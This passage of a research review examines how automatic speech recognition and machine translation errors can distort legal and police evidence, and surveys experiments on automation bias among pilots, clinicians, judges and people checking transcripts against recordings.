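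Errors in politeness are harder to score, but they can matter just as much. Spanish has a familiar and a formal word for "you", while English has only one, so a translation into English can hide whether a message was respectful or contemptuous. A translation into Spanish has to use one or the other, even though the English doesn't show which is right. An officer's "Would you mind opening the bag?" might also be translated as a blunt order, which matters because whether the person felt free to refuse can determine whether she consented.

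### Languages and dialects with little training data

Most of these examples involve English and another widely used language. Translation software generally does worse with languages that have less training text, and a list of supported languages does not show how much worse.

*LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a visit to an American emergency call centre that had introduced automatic translation for text messages to 911. The supplier advertised 55 languages, but some of the county's most common languages were missing. Two colleagues had difficulty using the system in Arabic and Nepali. The Arabic version was designed for Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, which people rarely use in text messages. The Nepali version recognised only the Devanagari script. Most local Nepali speakers belong to a Bhutanese-Nepali community that texts almost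 entirely in Latin letters, and the colleague who tested the Nepali version was not sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard.

The supplier had given the staff no accuracy figures, and no human translator checked the output at the time or afterwards. The researchers had one session with the system and too few real messages to measure an error rate. Even so, finding the Nepali problem required only asking one Nepali speaker to send a text.

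Machine translation can get rare words wrong even when the rest of a passage is fine. In a test of three commercial models on Ancient Greek medical writing, experts found that critical errors clustered around technical terms that seldom or never appear in the surviving literature. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) warns that a reader who does not know Greek cannot detect these errors because the English is fluent. The test did not cover legal texts, but the legal terms of a small country may be just as rare in a model's training data.

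### What a high score can hide

Measurements on real legal text are still fairly scarce, and scores need to be read in light of how difficult the source text was. The Orange County trial used educational material, which is easy to translate. Elsayed tested a harder text, a 30-minute legal argument of 3,553 words, and found 17 errors, four of them critical.

The scoring method gives 10 penalty points for a critical error, 5 for a major one and 1 for a minor one, then divides the total by the number of words:

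score = (1 − penalty points / words in the source) × 100

The Arabic scored 99.2% for terminology, 98.8% for accuracy and 99.2% for fluency, which Elsayed called outstanding. But in a text of this length, one critical error lowers the score by only 0.28 percentage points, so a translation that reversed the meaning of a central claim and made no other mistake would score 99.7%. Word error rate has the same weakness, as the missing "not" showed.

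### How a misheard word becomes a good sentence

YouTube's speech recognition first produced an English transcript of the Egyptian speech, and Google's software then translated that transcript into Arabic. Many speech translation systems use these two steps. The second step receives only text, so it cannot check the transcript against the audio.

Sometimes the error is easy to spot. In one example, a speaker addressed "this august court", meaning a dignified court. The transcript capitalized "August", and the Arabic translation referred to the court of the month of August.

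Another error in the same speech is much harder to notice. The speaker was discussing Article 49 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which prohibits an occupying power from forcibly moving people out of their homes.

1. The speaker probably said "forced transfers". Spoken aloud, the end of "forced" runs into the "t" of "transfers", so it sounds almost the same as "force transfers".
2. The speech recognition software printed "Force transfers".
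3. The translation software treated "force" as a noun and produced Arabic that means "transfers of force".

Someone reading the Arabic would think that Article 49 prohibits transfers of force, perhaps the movement of troops. The sentence is grammatical and fits a speech about military occupation, and nothing in it suggests that the speaker meant people being driven from their homes. A bilingual reviewer who compared the Arabic with the English transcript could approve it, because it is a reasonable translation of the transcript. The reviewer would have to play the recording or know the article to find the error.

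This may have happened in the study. Elsayed marked the sentence as faulty because the Arabic contained an unnecessary pronoun, but did not list the change from "forced" to "force" among the 17 errors. The true number is therefore probably higher than 17.

Noise makes the problem worse. In translations of noisy recordings, Papi and colleagues found that the speech recognition step often produced text that wasn't in the speech, and that the language model after it repeated or amplified these errors. A better language model may not help much. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) had several models answer spoken questions in Korean, where a single wrong character can change a question's meaning. Recognition errors reduced the performance of strong and weak models by similar proportions, because the lost information was no longer in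 the text.

### Systems that translate speech directly

A direct system translates audio without first transcribing it. Some direct systems produce text, while speech-to-speech systems produce a spoken translation. In principle, skipping the transcript avoids the "force" error, since the software still has the sound when it chooses the translated word.

The evidence on whether this works is mixed. Papi and colleagues tested only systems with text output. Chains were the most reliable overall, but most of the large language models that accept audio coped at least as well with noise. In a small check by native speakers, the audio model made 10 omissions and the chain made 6. *NaijaS2ST* (2026) found that the best direct systems beat a chain at translating speech in Nigerian languages into text. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that chains coped better with noise, the opposite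 of what Papi and colleagues found, but it tested different models on different tasks. A court would therefore have to test a system on its own kind of recordings.

That study also casts doubt on how direct some of these systems are. One of the two models it examined, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like a chain, as if it first turned the speech into words internally and then worked from those words. The models kept information about the manner of speaking but did not use it, so a frightened "yes" and a confident one might come out the same.

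A further drawback of direct systems for courts is that they may not leave a transcript in the original language. A chain does leave one, and a bilingual reviewer can use it to find out whether the software misheard a word or mistranslated it. If police use a speech-to-speech system at a station counter and nobody records the conversation, there may be nothing to check.

### What readers react to

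A reader who knows only the language of the translation can judge its fluency but has little basis for judging its adequacy. In a 2018 pilot study with 89 American participants, Martindale and Carpuat tested how this affects trust. Everyone saw five translations of news passages. The first three and the last were good. The fourth was good for one group, clumsy for the second and misleading for the third. After each one, participants rated their trust in the system, then saw a human translation and could change their rating.

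The clumsy translation cut average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, though trust recovered with the next good translation. The misleading one lowered trust by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw a good translation. Even after reading the human version, people trusted the misleading translation about as much as before (3.11, against 3.00).

The researchers had expected misleading translations to reduce trust more than clumsy ones. But each group saw only one bad example, and nobody checked whether participants had understood the human translation well enough to notice the contradiction. A wrong translation also had no consequences for participants.

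Xiao and colleagues addressed some of these problems in a larger study at a language museum in Washington, D.C. Their 452 participants helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find something she had lost. In each of four rounds, participants saw a Spanish message with an English translation and rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic. They then chose which of two pictures matched the message, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and found out whether they had chosen correctly.

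The first and last translations were correct, and the middle two contained errors. One group saw fluency errors that did not point to the wrong picture, such as "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase". A second group saw adequacy errors that also did not point to the wrong picture. The third group saw adequacy errors that did. For instance, "Había varias pantallas chicas" means "There were several small screens", but the translation was "There were several girls in glasses", and one of the pictures showed a girl in glasses.

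| Knowledge of Spanish | Participants | Errors they noticed | Choice of picture when the translation was misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | None | Less accurate |
| Some | 353 | Fluency errors only | Less accurate |
| High | 36 | Fluency and adequacy errors | No significant change |

In the researchers' statistical model, a misleading translation cut the odds of a correct choice to about a ninth of those with a correct translation, although the effect depended on how much Spanish the person knew. Knowing some Spanish was not enough to prevent it. A police officer with school Spanish, for example, may feel able to check a translation but miss the errors that matter.

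Surprisingly, people with no Spanish missed even the fluency errors, which English speakers had spotted when the researchers tested the materials. The study had few participants with no Spanish, which makes a real effect harder to detect. These participants may also have assumed that odd wording came from the original.

### Relying on a translation without trusting it

Xiao and colleagues conclude from the museum results that people without good Spanish over-relied on the translations because they had no strategy for judging them and did not know what else to do. The results suggest that overconfidence in the software was not why people followed wrong translations, since participants who knew less Spanish were less confident in their choices, and the type of error made no significant difference to anyone's confidence.

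"No strategy" is slightly too strong. Some of these participants did try to compare the Spanish with the English, especially after a misleading translation had made them lose points. They still had to choose a picture, but the comparison did not help them because they could not read one of the two texts.

Errors did make people slightly less willing to use the system again. On a five-point scale, willingness to reuse it averaged 2.90 after misleading errors and 3.00 after harmless adequacy errors. It was lower still after fluency errors, at 2.81, even though these did not lead people to the wrong picture. The differences are small, and museum visitors who volunteer for a language study are not typical of the public. Nothing serious depended on their answers, so the study cannot show how a detective or a defendant would behave.

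Deng and colleagues' interviews with 20 American clinicians are useful evidence because the clinicians' decisions had real consequences. Many of them distrusted machine translation and treated it as a last resort. One family doctor used Google Translate "out of sheer desperation" when no interpreter for a rare language answered the phone at six in the morning. A surgeon used it only for Spanish, which she knew well enough to check. Clinicians took the time to find an interpreter when they needed a patient's consent.

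Some over-reliance in courts and police work is probably of this kind. An investigator with thousands of messages in Tigrinya and no interpreter may doubt the software but still have to use it to decide which messages to follow up. A defendant who receives a translated charge may have no other version she can read. Both depend on the translation without necessarily trusting it, so their over-reliance is not automation bias.

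Warnings alone are therefore unlikely to solve the problem. An investigator who reads "this translation may contain errors" still doesn't know which of thousands of messages are mistranslated. The warning can still help people who have an alternative, like the clinicians who called an interpreter for consent. A later section examines the evidence for other aids, such as translating the output back into the original language or flagging doubtful passages.

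Sometimes the person best able to catch a translation error is the one whose words are being translated. At the emergency call centre, the dispatcher sees both the original message and the translation but usually cannot read the original. The person in danger often knows some English and might notice a mistake, but the system does not show her the translation, the language it has detected, or even a notice that software is translating her words. Court and colleagues recommend showing the translation to both sides. The centre already provides human interpreters for voice calls, so a caller who noticed an error could ask for one if it was safe for her to speak.

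## What experiments show about automation bias in high-stakes decisions

Unlike the museum visitors who knew no Spanish, a police officer with an automatic transcript can usually check it by playing the recording. Psychologists have studied since the 1990s whether people who can check a machine's output actually do. Most of this research was in aviation and medicine, and some involved judges who receive computerised risk scores, so it applies only indirectly to transcripts and translations.

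### Why people stop checking

Checking automated output takes attention, which people have to divide among their tasks. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey centred their 2010 synthesis of studies from aviation, medicine and the military on this problem. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they distinguished complacency, a tendency to rely on automated advice, from bias, a tendency to adopt the advice without verifying it, and explained both by how people allocate attention. On this account, an officer with no special faith in computers can still over-rely on a transcript because she has other cases open and checking it seems less urgent.

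Experience with a good tool makes checking seem even less worthwhile. If the first 50 pages of a transcript were right, a reader can reasonably expect the next one to be right too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on AI risks, says people follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of an error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. It also says that a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts automation bias, and that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

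People may also feel that the tool has taken over part of their job, and they can feel the same way about colleagues. A typist, an officer, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer may all handle an interview transcript, and each may assume that another has checked it against the recording.

Users also defer more to a system as its output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education. Checking a doubtful sentence in an interview transcript takes more effort than spotting a spelling mistake, because the officer has to open the recording, find the place and perhaps listen several times. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes earlier evidence on whether time pressure worsens the bias as ambiguous and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

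### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Suppose an automatic transcript contains, on average, one meaning-changing error in every 500 lines. A reviewer who checks every line against the recording will find nothing wrong 499 times out of 500, so a reviewer who approves every line without listening will be right 99.8% of the time.

If checking a line takes 20 seconds and the careful reviewer notices every error she hears, she spends 500 × 20 = 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 47 minutes, for each error she finds. If she notices half of them, that rises to about five and a half hours.

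The reward is also unpredictable. If errors occur at random, the chance of finding none in n lines is:

P(no error in n lines) = (499/500)^n

A reviewer who carefully checks 500 lines has a 37% chance of finding no errors, and one who checks 1,000 lines has a 14% chance. Reviewers who skip the check usually don't hear about any errors either, because nobody can tell them about errors that nobody noticed.

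The same error rate is more serious for a suspect, because a 250-line interview has a 39% chance of containing at least one meaning-changing error. The reviewer has to spend time checking for these errors, but the suspect suffers the consequences of any she misses.

Some current transcripts have far more than one error in 500 lines. At ten words a line, the rate that Harrington and colleagues found for Punjabi English speakers works out at about 100 plausible errors in 500 lines that change the meaning. A transcript with only one would have to come from a much better system or have already been corrected. Better software is still an improvement even if reviewers become less alert, because a reviewer who catches 90 of 100 errors leaves ten in the transcript, while one who misses the only error leaves one. But a high catch rate on a poor system is weak evidence of how many errors people would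 catch on a good one.

### The cockpit simulations

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied automation bias in the 1990s with Kathleen Mosier, Mark Burdick and others. *Automation*, her report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students completed simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and pressing a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers warned this group that the aid could make mistakes but said the gauges and map were always right.

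The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events that required a response. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed an average of 0.18. The comparison shows that the aid caused most of these omission errors, since students without it were watching the gauges and saw almost everything.

The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. Students made commission errors by following an average of 3.92 of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, but this is a correlation, so the feeling may not have caused the errors.

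Overall, students with the aid still did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A police force could see the same pattern with transcription software.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Similarly, people in the museum experiment followed wrong translations without being especially confident in them. Asking officers whether they trust their transcription software may therefore reveal little about whether they check its output.

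Skitka also tested whether people ignore contrary evidence after seeing it or fail to look at it. In a written scenario, 70 students imagined they were pilots with a damaged engine. The computer's instruction was to shut down engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. For each of 18 decisions, the students read how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Most students chose whichever source was more reliable.

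Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had followed wrong instructions mainly because they had not checked the gauges. The student study is weaker evidence than the simulations, because its scenario was hypothetical and the students had nothing else to do. But it suggests that software could prevent some errors by making the recording as easy to access as the transcript. Unlike the reading on a cockpit gauge, which stays the same whatever the computer recommends, what a person hears on a recording can change after they read the transcript.

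### When doctors receive wrong advice

In 2012 Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed research on automation bias, mainly in the use of software that supports clinical decisions. As *Stuck on Suggestions* explains, they proposed measuring the bias by counting cases in which a person first answered correctly, then switched to the system's wrong answer. This separates errors caused by the software from those the person would have made anyway.

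The largest effects come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The wrong suggestions sharply reduced accuracy among radiologists at every level of experience.

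*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* compared experienced and inexperienced clinicians who used software to help diagnose autism. The clinicians were less accurate when the software suggested the wrong diagnosis, though those cases may also have been harder to diagnose.

| Task | Participants | Accuracy with correct advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating mammograms | Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
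| Rating mammograms | Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Rating mammograms | Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Diagnosing autism | Clinicians with varied experience | 62.5% | 40.0% |

These figures compare results with wrong advice to results with correct advice. Some of the drop comes from losing useful help, so the figures overstate the harm relative to having no software.

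*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Because the advice contained errors in only half the cases, the effect on those cases could have been about twice as large.

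The control group in the trial also had ChatGPT's advice, but without the errors, so the 14-point drop does not show that doctors with partly wrong advice do worse than doctors with none. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026), a summary of the research, wrongly describes the drop as relative to unassisted physicians.

Other recent studies found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a 2025 radiography study, incorrect AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. AI feedback as a whole still helped both groups, even though the AI performed poorly.

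The most reassuring result comes from a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), in which pathologists examined cases with and without an AI model's prediction. The prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or about one in 44. After the pathologists saw the AI's answer, their accuracy improved more often than it fell. It fell in only 32 readings, and only 12 of these met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. These pathologists could examine the tissue themselves, roughly like an officer who has a clear recording and knows how to use it.

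Errors in all of these experiments were more common than one in 500. Skitka's aid failed to announce 6% of events, and the mammogram suggestions were wrong in 30% of the cases after the first ten. Participants therefore had more chances to learn that the tool was unreliable than a reviewer with a very accurate transcript would. Automation bias in real cases could be stronger than the experiments suggest for that reason, or weaker because real cases have consequences.

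### Whether the source matters

People follow wrong advice from other people too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice but researchers labelled some of it as AI advice. Wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy under either label. A wrong transcript from a typist might mislead an officer just as much as one from AI.

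An experiment on grading found that labelling a score as AI-generated sometimes affects how well experts correct it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked education experts to review student work with a deliberately wrong score, either too harsh or too generous. The researchers measured how far each expert's revised mark was from an objective rating. For scores that were too harsh, this gap was 22% larger if the label said that AI had produced the score, but the label made no clear difference for scores that were too generous.

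For a public official, reviewing a file is more like grading than flying a plane. If the grading result carried over to police transcripts, reviewers might not correct an error that harmed a suspect as fully when they knew that software had made it. Nobody seems to have tested this, and an essay leaves much more room for opinion than a recording does.

### Expertise, training, explanations and accountability

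In the mammogram and radiography studies, experience reduced the bias but did not remove it. Even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half the mammograms correctly when the advice was wrong. It is also unclear what would count as expertise with transcripts. A detective with 20 years' experience may be good at interviewing suspects but have no special skill at hearing a quiet "not" in a poor recording.

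The evidence on training is mixed. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had all completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, but wrong AI advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have reduced the effect without eliminating it.

Skitka compared training and other safeguards in a second simulator experiment, in which 144 students worked alone or in pairs. One group learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, another that they must verify them, and a third also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

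Only the explanation of the two kinds of error made a significant difference. Participants who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. The explanation did not reduce omission errors.

Adding a second person had no significant effect on either kind of error. Each co-pilot was supposed to help watch the display but also had multiplication problems to solve. The setup was artificial, but a prosecutor who receives a transcript along with the rest of a case file is in a similar position. The result suggests that sending a transcript to more people does not help much unless one of them has the time and a clear duty to compare it with the recording.

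Explanations from the software can help or make matters worse. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. It also describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with the diagnosis they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. Fluent explanations might be especially persuasive, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

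*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that step-by-step reasoning from an AI model increased doctors' accuracy in radiology cases by 12.2% compared with no AI, and that it also worked better than the AI's standard answer without an explanation. The reasoning gave doctors something to compare with the case. An explanation of why a speech recognition system chose a certain word would probably be less useful to an officer than hearing the word.

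Accountability seems to reduce automation bias more when people feel it themselves than when others impose it. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they analysed the results afterwards, and these pilots may have been more careful people to begin with.

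Requiring an officer to certify that a transcript is accurate resembles the accountability the researchers imposed. The signature shows who is responsible, but this experiment gives little reason to expect that it will make the officer listen to the recording. The pilots also tended to "remember" expected signals that had never appeared, and an officer who confirms a transcript from memory could make the same mistake.

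### Judges often overrule risk scores

American courts often give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on how such scores affect decisions and finds that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial (n = 1,891) of the Public Safety Assessment, a score that judges use when deciding whether to release someone before trial. Among judges who received the score, decisions matched its recommendation 70% of the time. This does not show that they deferred to the score, because they might have made the same decisions without it. Their rates of wrongly predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not receive the score.

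Other studies report frequent overrides. In Virginia, the influence of a score used in sentencing decreased over time, the opposite of what one would expect if judges were increasingly deferring to it. In a laboratory study, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing a risk score.

Judges who overrule an algorithm do not always make better decisions. One study of 62 judges found that some outperformed the algorithm, apparently by making good use of facts it did not have, such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse, and were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, even though this is a weak predictor of whether someone will commit another crime. In Virginia, judges tended to depart from algorithmic advice in ways that gave Black defendants longer sentences.

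Judges also have good reason to doubt these scores. One test compares a person who later reoffended with one who did not, and checks whether the first had the higher score. A coin toss would get half of these comparisons right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review in which pretrial tools got between 64% and 73% right.

A more recent experiment, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), tested a more general tool by randomly assigning 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an AI assistant for legal research and writing, with training designed for it. The second received JudgeGPT with only general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. The researchers estimate that courts in a district with the median share of judges in the first group resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals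 fell slightly.

Judges who received the special training also asked JudgeGPT fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers take more work to verify, and used it more for tasks such as improving text. This suggests that training can steer people away from uses where they are likely to miss errors. But the experiment measured productivity, appeals and the quality of judges' writing, not how often judges accepted a false answer. A fall in appeals is only indirect evidence that they accepted fewer, since a party has to notice an error before appealing over it.

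### When people distrust algorithms

Some people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is more accurate than the alternative. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. An officer who stops using transcripts after one ridiculous error may miss evidence in recordings that nobody has time to play in full.

A person can also distrust AI advice and still rely on it too much. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study, found that participants, mostly nurses, trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who generally relied on their own judgement and followed correct AI advice more than incorrect advice. These specialists were looking at images of skin, so they had the evidence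 and expertise to form their own opinion.

Algorithm aversion depends on people noticing the mistake, and the fluent but misleading translation in Martindale and Carpuat's experiment hardly reduced trust. Distrust therefore offers the least protection against fluent mistranslations, which are the most serious errors.

### Advice and records

The information each person had helps to reconcile the results from judges and doctors. A judge who receives a risk score knows that it is a prediction, has the case file and often has her own view of the defendant, so she can weigh the score against other information. Doctors with access to the underlying evidence can also reject wrong advice, as the pathologists usually did, but the mammogram experiment shows that access alone is not enough.

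Someone who reads "I did do it" in an AI transcript is likely to think about what the suspect meant or whether she was telling the truth, and may not realize that software chose those words because they scored higher than the alternatives. Readers may make the same mistake with a translated message, because its English words look like the sender's own. Judges who readily overrule a risk score might therefore accept a faulty transcript without realizing that they are taking a computer's advice. This is a plausible inference from the research, but none of these experiments tested it.

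Two American cases are consistent with this explanation. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank, federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out nonexistent allegations, misstated case outcomes and invented quotations. Lawfare, a legal publication, reports that two federal judges acknowledged their staff had used AI to draft orders containing such errors. The false passages looked like records of what other people had written or decided. The parties caught them because they knew the case and could look up the originals. The cases do not show whether the judges knew that AI had produced the text when they approved it, so they are clearer examples of failed checking than of automation bias.

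No published experiment appears to have tested judges or jurors on faulty AI transcripts or translations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left transcription out of their review, and JudgeGPT gave judges legal assistance, not a record of testimony. The percentages from radiologists and students therefore cannot be used to estimate how many jurors would believe a transcript with a missing "not". The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people read or correct transcripts while listening to recordings.

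Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's. Overall, giving a human the final say eliminated this difference, even when the human barely scrutinised the algorithm's recommendation, but in some groups it only reduced the difference. A court that adds a human reviewer may therefore reassure the public even if the reviewer catches no errors, so public confidence is a poor substitute for testing the reviewer's performance. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), one of the researchers behind the grading experiment made a similar point about schools, saying that people tend to assume human oversight works instead of testing it.

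## What happens when people check a transcript against the recording

The students in Skitka's flight simulator followed wrong instructions mainly because they did not look at the gauges. An officer who checks the transcript line by line against the recording avoids that mistake, but she may still miss a wrong word because reading the transcript can change what she hears.

### Sound and expectation

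People understand speech partly from the sounds they hear and partly from what they expect to hear. Harrington calls these "bottom-up" and "top-down" information, and says that listeners rely more on expectation as the sound gets worse. ASR software does something loosely similar when it weighs how well a phrase fits the sound against how common the phrase is, but detectives' expectations also come from what they know about the case.

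Helen Fraser, a linguist who directs a research centre on language evidence at the University of Melbourne, has worked on this problem since the late 1990s. She explains in *Forensic Transcription* that even in a good recording of a conversation, the sound alone rarely contains enough information to identify every word. Listeners don't notice because they unconsciously use context to fill the gaps.

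A suggested phrase can also fill gaps in what people hear, even when they know it is wrong. The comedian Peter Kay suggests to audiences that a song lyric is "just let me staple the vicar", then plays them the lyric, which is actually "just let me state for the record". People hear the suggested words even though they know the singer can't have meant them.

Priming is often useful. An accurate transcript may help someone follow a recording that made no sense to them before. But an inaccurate one can produce the same feeling of suddenly hearing clearly.

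Knowledge of the case can also prime a listener before there is a transcript. Harrington describes a recording in which police believed the speakers were discussing weights of drugs. Richard Rhodes, a director of a private forensic speech laboratory, was instructed to transcribe it independently. The resulting transcript showed that the speakers were discussing how much weight they could lift at the gym.

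Fraser's experiments test whether a suggested phrase changes what people report hearing in a recording. This is a much more direct effect than those claimed in some famous priming studies that have a poor reputation, in which subtle cues, such as reminders of money, supposedly changed how people behaved. Scientific American's *What’s Next for Psychology’s Embattled Field of Social Priming* covers the dispute over those studies. The suggested phrase changed what people reported hearing in all of Fraser's experiments described below. Their main weakness is that they come from a small group of researchers and use only a few recordings.

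### The whisper in a murder trial

One of these recordings comes from an Australian murder trial. A court had already convicted the killer, and the question was whether the defendant had made a pact with the killer to commit the murder, which would make the defendant equally guilty, or only to conceal it, which was a less serious crime. Police had secretly recorded the defendant, and a detective transcribed one very indistinct whisper as "At the start we made a pact". The jury convicted the defendant of murder, and the sentence was 30 years.

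Fraser examined the recording in 2011, after the trial, and concluded that the sounds did not support the detective's phrase at all. The prosecution had circumstantial evidence of a plan to kill, but the phrase was the only direct evidence of a pact.

The transcript had passed every check the law required. The trial judge confirmed that the detective had listened to the recording many times. The judge also listened to it personally, asked for the defence's views, and told the jury that the recording was the evidence and that they should use the transcript only as an aid. The defence had objected to the transcript but could not offer a more plausible version.

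The defendant had no appeals left, so the defence used Fraser's report to apply for a review of the conviction. The application failed, partly on the ground that the jurors had been free to decide for themselves what was on the recording.

In *The power and persistence of contextual priming*, Fraser and Stevenson (2014) played people an excerpt from the recording, first without a transcript and then with suggested ones. Nobody heard anything like the pact phrase until the researchers suggested it. Among people who knew nothing about the case, the suggestion had a weak but statistically significant effect. In a second experiment, participants first learned a story similar to the one at the trial, which made the transcript more believable. A majority then accepted the phrase, which seemed to confirm the story and clearly influenced many of their verdicts.

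### A phrase the researcher made up

*‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there* (Fraser, 2018) tested whether an arbitrary transcript, rather than an inaccurate police one, could also persuade listeners. It used one minute of the same recording and an invented phrase, "Adelaide bank account", which Fraser chose because a few syllables vaguely suggested it to some listeners.

The 76 participants were native English speakers with average or better hearing. They knew only that the recording might be forensic. They listened online as often as they liked and wrote down what they heard in each quarter of the minute. Almost all of them (93%) heard "money" in the third quarter, but their transcripts otherwise varied widely; one person heard "money barbeque garden shed".

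The survey software then split the participants at random into two groups. One group was asked to listen again and try to find the invented phrase, and the other to try to find the detective's phrase. Afterwards, everyone could choose to transcribe the recording a second time.

| Response | "Adelaide bank account" | "At the start we made a pact" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the full phrase before seeing it | 1 of 76 (1%) | 0 of 76 (0%) |
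| After seeing it, "definitely" heard it in the expected place | 25 of 37 (68%) | 6 of 39 (15%) |
| After seeing it, "thought" they heard it there | 12 of 37 (32%) | 5 of 39 (13%) |
| Wrote the full phrase there in a second transcript | 24 of 30 (80%) | 7 of 31 (23%) |

Everyone who looked for the invented phrase reported hearing it. The task may have encouraged this, because asking people to find a phrase implies that it is there. But four fifths of those who made a second transcript included the phrase in it.

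For both phrases, a smaller share of people wrote the phrase than had said they could hear it. Fraser suggests that transcribing makes people more skeptical than listening for particular words does. The comparison is imperfect because about a fifth of participants skipped the second transcript. If Fraser is right, the usual way of checking a transcript makes officers less skeptical than transcribing would, because reading a line and then playing the recording to confirm it is close to listening for particular words.

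Participants did not accept every suggestion equally. The invented phrase was much more persuasive than the detective's because it fitted the rhythm of the syllables better. A quarter of participants had written "bank account" before anyone suggested it. ASR errors often sound like the right words too, and Harrington and colleagues expect those that also make sense in context to be the hardest to spot.

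Although 24 people wrote "Adelaide bank account", Fraser concludes that nobody knows what the speaker said at that point. All but one of them wrote the phrase on its own, without accounting for the syllables around it. Agreement between several people who have all read the same transcript is weak evidence that the transcript is right.

The suggestion also affected a different part of the recording. In the first quarter of the minute, 3% of participants had originally written "bank". Among those who had since looked for "Adelaide bank account" in the recording, 37% wrote "bank" there. One error in an automatic transcript could therefore change how a checker hears other lines, including some that the software got right.

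### Confidence and the emergency call

In 1994 David Bain called the emergency services in New Zealand and said he had found his family dead. A jury convicted him of murdering them, but after a long series of appeals he was retried in 2009. While digitising the call for the retrial, a police officer thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing. Nobody had noticed anything special about those seconds at the first trial.

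Phonetics experts on both sides agreed that the officer was wrong, although they disagreed about what the sounds were. The court removed the four seconds from the version played to the jury, which acquitted Bain. The legal safeguards worked in this case, but they required experts for both sides and extensive legal argument at the highest level.

Fraser, Bruce Stevenson and Tony Marks later used the call to find out what might have happened if the jury had seen the officer's transcript. At first, none of their 190 participants heard the phrase, but about a third did after the researchers suggested it. The researchers then said that experts on both sides had rejected the phrase, but about half of those who had heard it did not change their minds. These participants were also more likely to judge the caller guilty. A warning may therefore come too late if someone has already read the transcript.

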